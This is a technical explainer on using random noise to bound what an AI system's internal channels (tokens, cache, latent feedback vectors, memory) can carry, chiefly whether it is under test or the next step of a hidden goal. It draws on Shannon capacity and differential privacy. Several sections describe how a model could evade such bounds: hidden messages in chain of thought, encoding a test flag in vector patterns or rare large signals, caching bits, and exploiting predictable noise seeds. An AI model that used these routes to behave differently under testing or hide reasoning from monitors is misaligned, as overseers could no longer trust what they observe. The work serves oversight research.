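# Using noise to bound the information that reaches an AI's memory or reasoning

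## What would be bounded, and where inside an AI system would the noise go?

Information theory is the mathematics of how much one signal can reveal about another. One of its central results is that random noise limits how much information a signal can carry, however the sender encodes it and however the receiver decodes it. Engineers have long relied on such limits to design telephone and radio links. The same mathematics applies inside an AI system, where one part of a computation passes numbers to another. If developers add enough noise in the right place, they may be able to prove that a particular fact does not get through, without first learning how the model represents the fact or what it would do with it.

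The most important information to bound is whether the model is in a test or in real use, because a model that recognises tests could behave well during them and differently afterwards. It is equally important to bound the next step of a hidden goal, meaning an aim the developers did not intend, because a model could pursue such a goal over a long task only if something preserved its plan from one step to the next.

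*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, described how a language model could come to hide information in the wording of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the comments, a reader suggested adding noise by deleting random parts of that reasoning. The post's author agreed that noise would reduce the capacity for hidden messages, but thought that demonstrating the problem should come before fixing it. That exchange was about text, but the question of noise is more pressing in newer designs that pass whole internal vectors (long lists of numbers) from one step to the next.

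### Measuring what gets through

Suppose an AI system contains a secret, S, which could be 0 for real use and 1 for a test. S affects some internal signal Z. Developers add noise to Z, and a later part of the model, called the reader, receives only the noisy version. The quantity to bound is the amount of information about S that the reader can get from it.

The usual measure is mutual information, which *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) defines as a difference between two uncertainties:

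I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average surprise in bits at seeing its value, and H(Z | S) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows S. For example, let S be the result of a fair coin flip and Z a report of that result. If the report is always right, H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | S) is 0, so the report carries 1 bit. If a faulty line reverses the report one time in four, H(Z) is still 1 bit, but H(Z | S) rises to 0.81, so the report carries only 0.19 bits. If the line reverses it half the time, the report carries no information. Even 0.19 bits is enough to guess well, since someone who simply believes that report is right 75 percent of the time.

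Mutual information can also be defined as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the distribution of Z for a given S and the distribution of Z overall. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses this equivalent definition in a proof. If a test and real use produce the same distribution of noisy vectors, the divergence is zero and no reader of the vectors can tell the test from real use.

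The guarantee itself comes from the data-processing inequality. Suppose the reader computes some output Y from Z, and has no other access to S. Then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; Z)

Later computation can sharpen, decode or rearrange the information Z holds about the secret, but it cannot add to it. Further noise can reduce it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* proves that each noisy step preserves at most a fraction of the information, and that this fraction depends on the step's noise. For the faulty line above, the fraction is one quarter, so if the coin report goes through a second such line, at most 0.047 of the 0.19 bits remain. The exact figure is 0.046.

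The inequality holds however intelligent the reader is, so a bound on Z applies to today's models and to far more capable ones. No test of a particular model can guarantee that. But mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the secret, which is at most 1 bit for a one-bit secret, so a limit of 2 or 20 bits on Z does not restrict how much Z can reveal about S. The limit has to be well below 1 bit to protect the secret.

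Without noise, there may be no useful limit on the information. An exact real number has infinitely many digits and could in principle store any message. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) adds noise to its model of an encoder because the mutual information would otherwise not be finite. Computers round their numbers, so the limit is finite even without noise, but it is enormous.

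### The channels of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers that transform it using the vectors of earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, samples one, and feeds it back in as the next input.

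That sampled token is the narrowest channel from one step to the next. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so each token can carry at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the internal vector behind that choice has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits of raw storage. For more recent models, *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of systems in which language models exchange internal states instead of text, gives 15 to 17 bits per token and more than 40,000 bits for a vector of 4,096 numbers or more. Capacity grows with the number of tokens, and *StateBridge* (2026), which proposes one such system, calculates that a 64-token message can carry about 1,101 bits. This is far less than 64 raw vectors can hold, but over a thousand times what is needed to pass on a one-bit secret.

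The second channel is the cache. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores two vectors per layer, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Information can therefore reach later steps without being written out as text. If a phrase in the prompt reveals that the model is being tested, that phrase remains available, in processed form, at every later step.

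Memory can also outlast a conversation. Many AI products save notes as text and load them in later sessions, but a designer could save internal vectors instead. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, are the slowest form of memory to change. Information stored in them during training is present in every later use of the model, and some designs keep adjusting the weights while the model works.

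Latent feedback is a newer channel, and the best-developed example dates from August 2026. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, start from a peculiarity of the cache. A vector from layer 10 can affect later tokens only from layer 11 upwards, so the model can never send it back to the bottom for another full round of processing. Only the sampled token makes that trip. Their design sends the top-layer vector along with it. If h is that vector and e is the vector for the sampled token, the next input is

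(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. So the hidden state supplies the content and the token only turns each entry up or down. The two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1 percent to the cost of a step.

Training the loop was hard because it can drift over thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues spent three quarters of training on the ordinary objective, then ran the model two or three times over the same text, shifting the top-layer vectors one position along each time. With only one- and two-pass batches, the loop became unstable beyond the length it had trained on. Making 3 percent of the batches three-pass stabilised it.

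They trained models of 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and found that these match or approach standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times more tokens. The extra passes raised training compute by 28 to 50 percent in the largest runs, so the design saves data more clearly than it saves compute. Turning the feedback on without changing the weights, which isolates the channel's effect, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.1 to 70.7 percent. Before instruction tuning, and without worked examples in the prompt, the models also tended to write shorter reasoning with feedback on, as one would expect if the vector now carries some intermediate results. The models are small and the gains are modest, but the gains give developers a reason to widen the channel that a noise bound would narrow. Wang and colleagues also warn that the design makes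 a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

The raw sizes below are for this model at 16 bits per number, assuming 96 numbers per attention head for the cache.

| Channel | What passes | Raw size |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | one choice among 100,352 | 16.6 bits per step |
| Latent feedback | a vector of 1,536 numbers | 24,576 bits per step |
| Cache | keys and values from 24 layers | about 590,000 bits per step |
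| Stored memory | text or saved vectors | whatever the designer allows |
| Weights | about 1 billion numbers | about 16 billion bits |

Raw size sets only an upper limit on the information carried, and a trained model probably uses far less. Wang and colleagues already add noise to the feedback vector, shifting each number randomly by at most 0.02, but they do so only during training, for stability.

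### Noise has to cover a cut

The data-processing inequality limits what the reader learns about the secret S only if all of that information comes through Z. If there is a second path, a bound on the first still holds, but it doesn't limit what the reader learns through the second. Developers therefore need a cut, which is a set of points that together block every path from the secret to its reader.

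Suppose a prompt reveals that the model is being tested, and the developers replace some of the model's sampled tokens with random ones. Even if they prove that the tokens now reveal almost nothing about the prompt, every later step can still draw on the prompt through the cache. Adding noise only to latent feedback leaves the same gap, since Wang and colleagues don't change the cache.

A transformer does have places for a complete cut. A cut across time adds noise to everything that later positions receive from earlier ones, which means the keys and values of every layer, the feedback vector and the tokens. A cut across depth adds noise to one layer's vector at every position, so all the layers above must work from noisy vectors, provided that no shortcut carries the input past that layer. Either cut has serious drawbacks. The noise affects the user's question as well as the secret, and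 a long prompt gives the reader thousands of noisy vectors, each of which may hold a trace of the same bit.

*GRIP* (2026), a design for reasoning systems, limits the information that passes through one path and leaves another open. At each step, it compresses a verified passage of text into four numbers, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and uses a standard capacity formula to limit what passes to roughly 2 to 4 bits. The part that writes the next step also receives the question and the earlier reasoning at full width, with about a thousand times the capacity. This second path is deliberate, but it means the limit applies only to the passage and not to a secret in the question.

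Caching can defeat a limit more subtly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that each step may output only a few bits. A single step could compute thousands of bits and cache them, and the next several thousand steps could output them with almost no further computation. Every step would obey the rule, but the rule might not constrain the system as a whole. One remedy the paper discusses is to limit the total number of bits to a fixed fraction of the total computation. It also mentions an argument that narrow bottlenecks could encourage a model to pack more information into each token.

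### Width and depth

Capacity measures how much information a hidden channel can carry, but much of the recent debate about monitoring AI reasoning is about how long a hidden computation can run. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a human can interpret, such as a written token. Each operation is a simple one on at most two numbers, so adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds of pairwise sums. The paper's upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

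In an ordinary transformer, the depth count restarts at every token. If the model reasons in vectors that nobody can interpret, the count continues across steps, so the depth grows with the number of steps. A persistent memory of such vectors removes any bound based on the model's size, because each session can build on hidden work from the last.

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, make the definition stricter about what counts as interpretable. A point qualifies only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, has since gained no new kinds of output, and still treats that output as the same type of data. They also allow more work in each operation, which lowers the figure for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 1,954. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their measure. A thousand steps of vector reasoning in a model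 like the smallest Gemma would reach about two million.

Wang and colleagues' claim that latent feedback adds no asymptotic depth is compatible with this, because the two claims concern different quantities. A standard model that writes a thousand tokens already performs a thousand passes in sequence, and feedback leaves that total roughly the same. However, feedback creates an unbroken path through unreadable vectors across all of those passes.

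Depth can also grow while the channels between steps stay the same. *The Information* reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", running through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought.

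A secret can get through even when depth is limited, because one bit needs only one step. Limiting width doesn't make reasoning readable. Sheffield and colleagues point to models that reason in newly invented tokens, each of which carries few bits but has no meaning that a human could look up. Width is the relevant quantity for the two secrets at issue here, though a hidden plan that has to develop over many steps also needs depth.

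### Bounds, estimates and failed attempts

A claim that little information gets through can mean any of three things. It may be a proved upper bound, which holds for every possible reader. It may be an estimate, fitted or measured on a particular system. Or it may mean only that someone tried to extract the secret and failed.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026), on language models that update their own weights, contains all three. It proves that the changed weights can hold at most 5.6 billion bits about a set of invented facts. In one experiment, the model received 10,000 facts and could afterwards recall 4,130 of them, or about 49,000 bits, which is less than the limit by a factor of more than 100,000. The recall figure counts only what the model reproduces word for word when prompted. The model may hold facts it cannot produce, so a failed recall is weak evidence that the information is absent.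 Small successes can also mislead, because the score has a floor of 6.5 percent that does not reflect what the model learned.

Even a mathematical bound may fail to limit information, because it may be a lower bound. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a proved upper bound in the thousands of nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) and a fitted estimate that is a lower bound. The paper notes that the estimate cannot tighten the upper bound, but then claims that a small estimate would prove the model's internal representation narrow. That does not follow, because the true quantity can be large even when a lower bound is near zero.

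Of the three, only the upper bound covers readers that nobody has built yet, but it is also the most likely to be too loose to use. A proven bound of 5.6 billion bits does not rule out the system receiving the answer to "is this a test?", which takes at most one bit.

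## How many bits can pass through a noisy vector?

To cover readers that nobody has built yet, an upper bound has to hold for every way of encoding the secret and every way of decoding it. Claude Shannon derived a bound of this kind for radio and telephone signals in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory. Suppose a vector has d numbers with an average squared size, or power, of P, and each number receives independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². One use of the vector can then carry at most

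C = (d/2) · log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits

The channel's capacity, C, is the largest mutual information it allows between its input and output, over all input distributions. If the secret S affects the noisy vector Z only through the original vector X, the data-processing inequality gives I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z), which is at most C.

### Where the formula comes from

Start with a single number X and add noise to get Z. The mutual information I(X; Z) is H(Z) − H(Z | X). Someone who already knows X is uncertain only about the noise, so the second term is the entropy of the noise, which is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) for a Gaussian. (Entropy has a slightly different definition for continuous quantities, but the subtraction works the same way.)

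The noise is independent of X, so their powers add and Z has power P + σ². A Gaussian has the greatest entropy of any distribution with that power, so H(Z) is at most ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)). Subtracting the noise entropy leaves at most ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits. For d numbers the limits add, and correlations between the numbers can only lower the total.

*Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) derives the same formula geometrically. A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. Noise moves the point about σ√d in a random direction, so each message needs its own ball of that radius. The received points all lie in a larger ball of radius √(d(P + σ²)). The number of small balls that fit inside is at most the ratio of the volumes, ((P + σ²)/σ²)^(d/2), whose logarithm is C.

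Shannon also proved that a sender can get arbitrarily close to this limit by coding over long enough signals, so a capable encoder could use most of the capacity. Gaussian noise lets the least information through for a given noise power, so it is the natural choice for a developer who wants a low limit.

### A vector of 4,096 numbers

If an internal vector has 4,096 numbers whose average square, P, is 1, its length (the square root of the sum of the squares) is 64. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate is as large as the signal on average, but it still lets up to 2,048 bits through.

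| Standard deviation of the noise | Limit per use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,636 bits |
| 1 | 2,048 bits |
| 10 | 29 bits |
| 54 | 1 bit |
| 172 | 0.1 bits |
| 544 | 0.01 bits |

When the noise is much stronger than the signal, the limit is close to 0.72 × (length/σ)² bits. It then depends only on the vector's total length relative to the noise, no longer on the number of coordinates. Cutting the limit by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much noise.

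A whole bit can survive noise 54 times larger than the signal. Shannon explained that each noisy number gives a little statistical evidence and that many of them together can give near certainty. For example, a model could mark a test with a fixed pattern of 4,096 plus and minus ones, and mark real use with the opposite pattern. A reader that knows the pattern can measure the noisy vector along that one direction, where the signal is +64 or −64 and the noise still has a standard deviation of only 54, so the reader guesses correctly about 88 percent of the time. The limit therefore has to be well below 1 bit, as in the lower rows of the table, but at those settings the vector also carries almost nothing about the user's question.

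For comparison, the latent-feedback model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* shifts each of its 1,536 numbers by at most 0.02 during training. Shannon's 1948 paper also gives a version of the limit for non-Gaussian noise. If the shifts are uniform and the numbers have an average size of 1, this limit is about 10,300 bits per step.

### Why the signal needs a hard cap

The formula limits the information only if something limits P. If a model multiplied its vector by 54, noise of standard deviation 54 would again allow 2,048 bits. Training could produce this change, because a larger vector also gets more useful information through the noise.

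Clipping prevents this by scaling any vector longer than a fixed value R down to length R before the system adds noise. Normalising scales every vector to length R, including shorter ones. Either way, P is at most R²/d on every input, including untested ones. Most transformers already normalise their vectors, but they usually multiply the result by learned numbers, which training can enlarge. The clip therefore has to come after that multiplication and immediately before the noise.

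A cap on each vector's length prevents rare, large signals that a measured average power would allow. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2014) considers a sender that usually transmits zero and very occasionally transmits a very large signal. In the 4,096-number example, the vector could be zero 99.99 percent of the time and have length 6,400 the rest of the time. Its average power would still be 1 per coordinate, but 6,400 is 118 times the noise's standard deviation of 54, so the reader would detect every large signal. If one input in 10,000 is a test, the model could signal every test without breaking the 1-bit limit, because mutual information is an average and so rare an event carries only about 0.0015 bits per use. With a cap at length 64, the model could not send the large signal.

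The proof needs little change when peak power is capped. Average power can't exceed peak power, so *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* obtains a valid upper bound by substituting the peak for P. Shannon found the exact capacity under a peak limit harder to calculate, but he showed that it approaches this bound as the noise grows, and high noise is the case that matters here.

### When the signal is uneven

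The internal vectors of real models vary much more in some directions than in others. A more precise limit takes this into account:

I(X; Z) ≤ ½ log₂ det(𝟙 + K/σ²)

K is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of numbers varies together, 𝟙 is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. The proof repeats the earlier subtraction, using the fact that a Gaussian vector has the greatest entropy for a given covariance. *Information Theory & Coding* (Wang, 2020) states this theorem for vectors of any size. An equivalent calculation finds the perpendicular directions along which the signal varies independently, computes ½ log₂(1 + λ/σ²) for each one, where λ is the signal's variance in that direction, and adds the results.

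Suppose the 4,096-number vector keeps its total power but varies in only 16 directions, with variance 256 in each. At a noise level of 1, the limit falls from 2,048 bits to 64. At a noise level of 54, it falls only from 1 bit to 0.97. Even if all the power lies in a single direction, up to 0.63 bits can still get through at that noise level. Counting only the directions in which the vector varies therefore lowers the limit substantially when noise is weak, but makes little difference at noise levels that could hide a one-bit secret.

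The lower figure also depends on a measured covariance, so it no longer applies if the model uses other directions on new inputs or after further training. Adding noise only in the directions the signal currently uses has the same weakness. Shannon showed that when noise is uneven across frequencies, the best sender shifts its power to the quieter ones. If the noise is equal in every direction, there is no quieter direction to shift to.

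### Rounding and random seeds

Even without noise, finite precision caps the number of bits a vector can carry. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors for an AI agent, gives this cap as d · log₂ B bits for a vector with d usable coordinates that can each take B values. For 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, that is 65,536 bits. Keeping only each number's sign still leaves a cap of 4,096 bits, twice what noise of standard deviation 1 allows.

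Rounding after the noise is added is harmless, because later processing cannot add information. But a computer draws the noise itself from a finite set of values, so the noise may fail to hide the signal. Suppose a crude generator produced only whole numbers, and the signal was 0.3 for a test and 0.7 for real use. The noisy value would differ from only one of those signals by a whole number, which would reveal whether it was a test however large the noise was. Real generators use much finer steps, but a proof still has to account for them. One remedy is to round the signal to the same steps as the noise before adding the two, and to calculate the information limit for that stepped noise.

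The proof also assumes that the reader cannot predict the noise. Shannon distinguished noise from distortion, a fixed change that a receiver can in principle undo. Software usually generates "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed. A reader that knows the seed can recompute the noise and subtract it, so for that reader the noise is only distortion. Reusing a seed leaks information even if the seed stays secret. If the system adds the same noise to two vectors, a reader can subtract one noisy vector from the other, which cancels the noise and reveals exactly how the original vectors differ.

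A short seed weakens the guarantee as well. A 32-bit seed can produce only about 4 billion noise vectors. Ignoring rounding, a reader with unlimited computing power could try them all, so the noise could hide at most 32 bits of a 2,000-bit message. The reader inside a model is unlikely to do this, but the guarantee would then depend on the reader's limited computing power, whereas an information-theoretic bound is supposed to hold for any reader. Drawing fresh noise from a physical source avoids the problem.

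Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, show that a predictable disturbance can seem to hide more than it does. They study language models that run their first layers on a user's device and send the resulting vectors to a cloud server, which might try to reconstruct the user's prompt. Some defences add a learned correction to each vector, but this removes no information if different vectors always remain different after the correction. In the experiments, an attacker trained alongside such a defence fell to about 50 percent accuracy in recovering the prompt's tokens, which measured how well the defence had adapted to that attacker. A newly trained attacker recovered more than 85 percent of the tokens from the same vectors.

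### Adding noise at every layer

Developers could add noise at many layers instead of one and hope that the losses accumulate. Under a strong data-processing inequality, each noisy step keeps at most a fraction η of the information, so n steps in a row keep at most ηⁿ of it.

For vectors clipped to length R, Polyanskiy and Wu derive

η ≤ 1 − 2Q(R/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds x. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the noisy versions of the two vectors that are furthest apart, meaning the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is a cautious figure. For the faulty line in the previous section, the same method gives a fraction of one half, although the true fraction is one quarter.

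In the 4,096-number example, noise with a standard deviation of 54 gives a fraction of 0.76, so ten such layers would leave at most 0.07 bits of a one-bit secret. At a standard deviation of 10, the fraction is 0.9999999998. At a standard deviation of 1, the fraction has about 890 nines after the decimal point, so no realistic number of layers would help. When the signal is strong relative to the noise, each layer can decode the message almost perfectly and retransmit it, like a repeater on a telegraph line.

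*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same idea to bound the gap between a neural network's performance on training data and on new data. A layer without randomness has a fraction of exactly 1, and for Gaussian noise the paper assumes that activations stay within fixed limits. It also covers dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero. If a layer has d numbers and each is deleted with probability δ, the fraction is 1 − δᵈ. For 4,096 numbers, even a 99 percent chance of deletion gives a fraction within about 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, because the guarantee must hold even if a message is copied into every coordinate.

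The paper's formula for Gaussian noise slightly underestimates how many bits can pass when activations can be negative, because outputs between −1 and 1 can be √2 times further apart than it assumes. The formula based on the clipped length R is safer. The paper also leaves residual connections to future work. These connections carry a layer's input past the layer, and transformers use them throughout, so the noise has to be added after the input and output are combined.

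With only an average limit on power, the guaranteed fraction is 1 at any noise level, because of the rare, enormous signals described above. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that information still fades along a chain of such channels, but in the worst case it shrinks only as fast as (log log n)/(log n), where n is the number of steps. That expression falls from 0.28 at a thousand steps to 0.19 at a million. If the power of every signal is capped, the information decays exponentially with the number of steps.

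The fractions multiply only along a chain that receives no new copy of the secret. If a noisy layer can look up the original prompt through the cache, it receives a new copy. An experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* illustrates how much a new copy can matter, although it involved no added noise. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to recall a value after long stretches of filler text and got none of 400 cases right. When the prompt restated the value every 128 tokens, it got 399 right.

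### GRIP

*GRIP*, published by Lirui Teng in August 2026, puts a noisy vector inside a working language-model system to improve accuracy. Systems that retrieve documents before answering often make little use of them, and Teng argues that this is because the question dominates the model's internal state. The design therefore passes retrieved evidence through a narrow channel, so that the limited capacity isn't used to repeat the question.

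At each of two reasoning steps, the system retrieves ten passages, picks the one that makes the next step most predictable, extracts a short span and checks that the passage supports it. A small network then turns the span into the four noisy numbers, with noise of variance 1. The decoder, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, receives the result as a single special token. Teng states a range of 2 to 4 bits per step. By Shannon's formula, P close to 1 gives 2 bits, and a power of 3 gives 4.

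On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GRIP gave exactly the right answer 76.5 percent of the time. A matched control, which used the same retrieval and checking but passed the evidence as ordinary text, scored 69.3 percent. The share of generated claims that the evidence did not support fell from 28.7 to 8.6 percent. Teng estimated that the evidence representation revealed 14.8 bits about the question in a standard retrieval system, 11.2 in the matched control and 0.47 in GRIP.

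Variations on the design separate the effect of noise from the effect of width. The limits below assume a power of 1.

| Evidence channel | Shannon limit | Estimated information about the question | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers with noise | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 74.2 |
| 4 numbers with noise (GRIP) | 2 bits | 0.47 bits | 76.5 |
| 8 numbers with noise | 4 bits | 1.82 bits | 75.1 |
| 16 numbers with noise | 8 bits | 4.73 bits | 72.8 |
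| 4,096 numbers with noise | 2,048 bits | 10.85 bits | 72.1 |
| 4 numbers without noise | set only by precision | 2.38 bits | 74.0 |

The fifth row has the same width and noise as the running example, and as the formula suggests, that much noise hardly restricts a vector that wide. The narrow channel sometimes made GRIP replace a rare name with a similar one. But the decoder did depend on the four numbers. When Teng replaced them with values from other cases, the score fell by 35.3 points, compared with 7.5 points in the same test on the control.

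GRIP guarantees much less than these results suggest. The 0.47 bits is an estimate from a fitted model whose bias varies with the width of the vector, so even the comparison with 14.8 is uncertain. The budget of 2 to 4 bits comes from a proved formula, but P in that formula is an average. Teng reports that P is about 1 after normalisation, yet the equation for the bottleneck contains no clip and multiplies by a learned matrix just before the noise is added. Capping the length of the four-number vector at 2 would prove the 2-bit limit for that channel.

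One of Teng's tests gives a reason to doubt the budget. GRIP normally keeps each extracted span in the context as text. When Teng removed that text, the evidence could pass only through the two noisy vectors, which had a combined budget of 4 to 8 bits. The score fell by 8.2 points to 68.3, about the same as the 68.2 of a standard system that reads whole passages. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 possibilities. Either the model already knew most of the answers or could narrow them down to a few, or the vectors carried more than their budget. Teng considers HotpotQA one of the benchmarks on which the model's prior knowledge matters less, which makes it more plausible that the vectors exceeded their budget.

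In normal operation, information can also bypass the noise through the text. The decoder completes each step before that step's span enters the context, so the limit applies to the span only during that step. At the next step, the decoder can read the whole span.

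## What does differential privacy promise about a single secret?

Shannon's formula limits the total information a vector can carry. When a secret has only two possible values, it is more useful to limit how well a reader could guess the true one, which differential privacy does. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 so that an organisation could publish statistics from a database while concealing any one person's data. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it.

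The definition compares two inputs, x and x′, that count as neighbours. Usually these are databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set of outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 10.5 percent more likely under one input than under the other. A positive δ allows for rare failures. For example, a procedure that publishes the whole database one time in 100,000, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

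*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) points out that the only randomness in this definition is the procedure's own noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how common tests are, unlike the mutual information between a signal and the secret. Later computation cannot weaken the guarantee, just as it cannot add information about the secret under the data-processing inequality.

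### Guessing through Gaussian noise

The sensitivity of a signal, Δ, is the furthest it can move, before noise, when the input changes to a neighbour. The Gaussian mechanism adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation, σ, that the designer sets in proportion to Δ. Dong and colleagues treat the result as a problem for an attacker, who sees one noisy output and has to decide which of two neighbouring inputs produced it. They prove that this is no easier than deciding whether a single number came from N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or from N(μ, 1), the same curve shifted by μ, where

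μ = Δ/σ

To prove this, first suppose the signal is a single number. The two inputs then produce two bell curves of width σ whose centres are at most Δ apart, and dividing by σ reduces this to the stated problem. If the signal is a vector, the noise has one part along the line that joins the two possible vectors and another part at right angles to it. The attacker learns nothing from the second part, because it has the same distribution for both inputs. That leaves a single number, with Δ now the straight-line distance between the vectors.

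When both inputs are equally likely, the attacker does best by setting a threshold halfway between the two centres. The guess is then right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. This agrees with the general formula for the best possible accuracy in guessing a fair one-bit secret, (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two output distributions.

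In the 4,096-number example, clipping keeps every vector within length 64, so two vectors can be at most 128 apart. With Δ = 128 and noise of standard deviation 54, μ is 2.37 and the best possible accuracy is Φ(1.185), or about 88 percent. The model described earlier, which marks tests and real use with opposite patterns, reaches exactly this accuracy, so no other encoding can do better.

Holding accuracy to 51 percent requires μ/2 to be at most 0.0251. The noise then needs a standard deviation of 64/0.0251, or about 2,550, which is 47 times the level that caps the vector at 1 bit. By the capacity formula, a vector with that much noise carries at most 0.00045 bits about anything, including the user's question.

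Average accuracy can understate the danger, because a reader may act only when it is confident. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) therefore also compares the rate of correct detections with the rate of false alarms. Suppose a reader is allowed to mistake real use for a test in only 0.1 percent of cases. It could still recognise 24 percent of tests at a noise level of 54, but only about 0.12 percent at 2,550, barely above its false-alarm rate.

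Many papers still report a single pair of ε and δ instead of μ, which can make noise look much weaker than it is. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained with noise. An attacker who accepts a 10 percent false-alarm rate can detect at most 61 percent of the training records, but the pair reported at δ = 0.00001 only guarantees a limit of 99.95 percent. The same thing happens in the running example, where a noise level of 2,550 gives the vector an ε of about 0.16 at that δ. Someone who knew only those two numbers could rule out accuracies above 54 percent, but not those between 51 and 54.

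As a rough guide, Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private. Kulynych and Honkela suggest setting μ to a fifth of ε when replacing an older guarantee that had δ = 0. They chose that ratio to be cautious about rare but confident detections.

### Bits are a poor unit for a one-bit secret

Since a cap of 1 bit does not by itself limit guesses about a one-bit secret, the figure of 88 percent comes from the sensitivity alone. Two standard inequalities show what a smaller cap would achieve. For a fair one-bit secret S and a noisy vector Z, Fano's inequality gives

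h(p) ≥ 1 − I(S; Z)

where p is the reader's error rate and h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Pinsker's inequality is looser but simpler. It says that accuracy can exceed 50 percent by at most √(I/2), with the information I in nats.

Because of the square root, even a small amount of information can noticeably improve a guess. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, calculate that a cap of 0.25 nats allows 83.78 percent accuracy, and that 1/1,024 of a nat still allows 52.21 percent. To limit accuracy to 51 percent, the cap has to be 0.0002 nats, or about 0.0003 bits. In the running example, the capacity formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of 3,200. Calculating the noise directly from the sensitivity gives 2,550, so using mutual information requires about 25 percent more noise.

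For larger secrets, mutual information can rank two systems in the wrong order. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gave an example that Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) repeat in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. Two programs each process a random 64-bit password. The first reveals the whole password if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise reveals only that they are not. The second always reveals the first nine bits. The first leaks 8.17 bits of mutual information and the second leaks 9, yet an attacker who sees the output can guess the password at least one time in eight with the first program and only one time in 2⁵⁵ with the second.

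Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess instead. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the probability of guessing the secret correctly in one try. For the faulty line in the coin example, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, compared with 0.19 bits of mutual information.

Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the reader learns something, if one value of the secret is much more likely than the other. Suppose one input in 100 is a test and the same faulty line reports "test". The probability of a test rises from 1 percent to 2.9 percent, but "real use" is still the better guess. The reader would guess "real use" whichever report arrived and be right 99 percent of the time overall, the same as with no report, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

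Maximal leakage, which Issa and colleagues define, removes the blind spot by taking the worst case over every secret that could depend on the input, including randomised ones. Despite that broad definition, it has a simple formula:

L = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

Maximal leakage, L, is the logarithm of a sum over outputs, where each output y contributes its highest probability under any input. It doesn't depend on how common each input is, as long as all of them are possible. For a channel that carries a one-bit secret, L equals log₂(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two output distributions, so a limit on L also limits guessing accuracy. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is at least as large as mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it.

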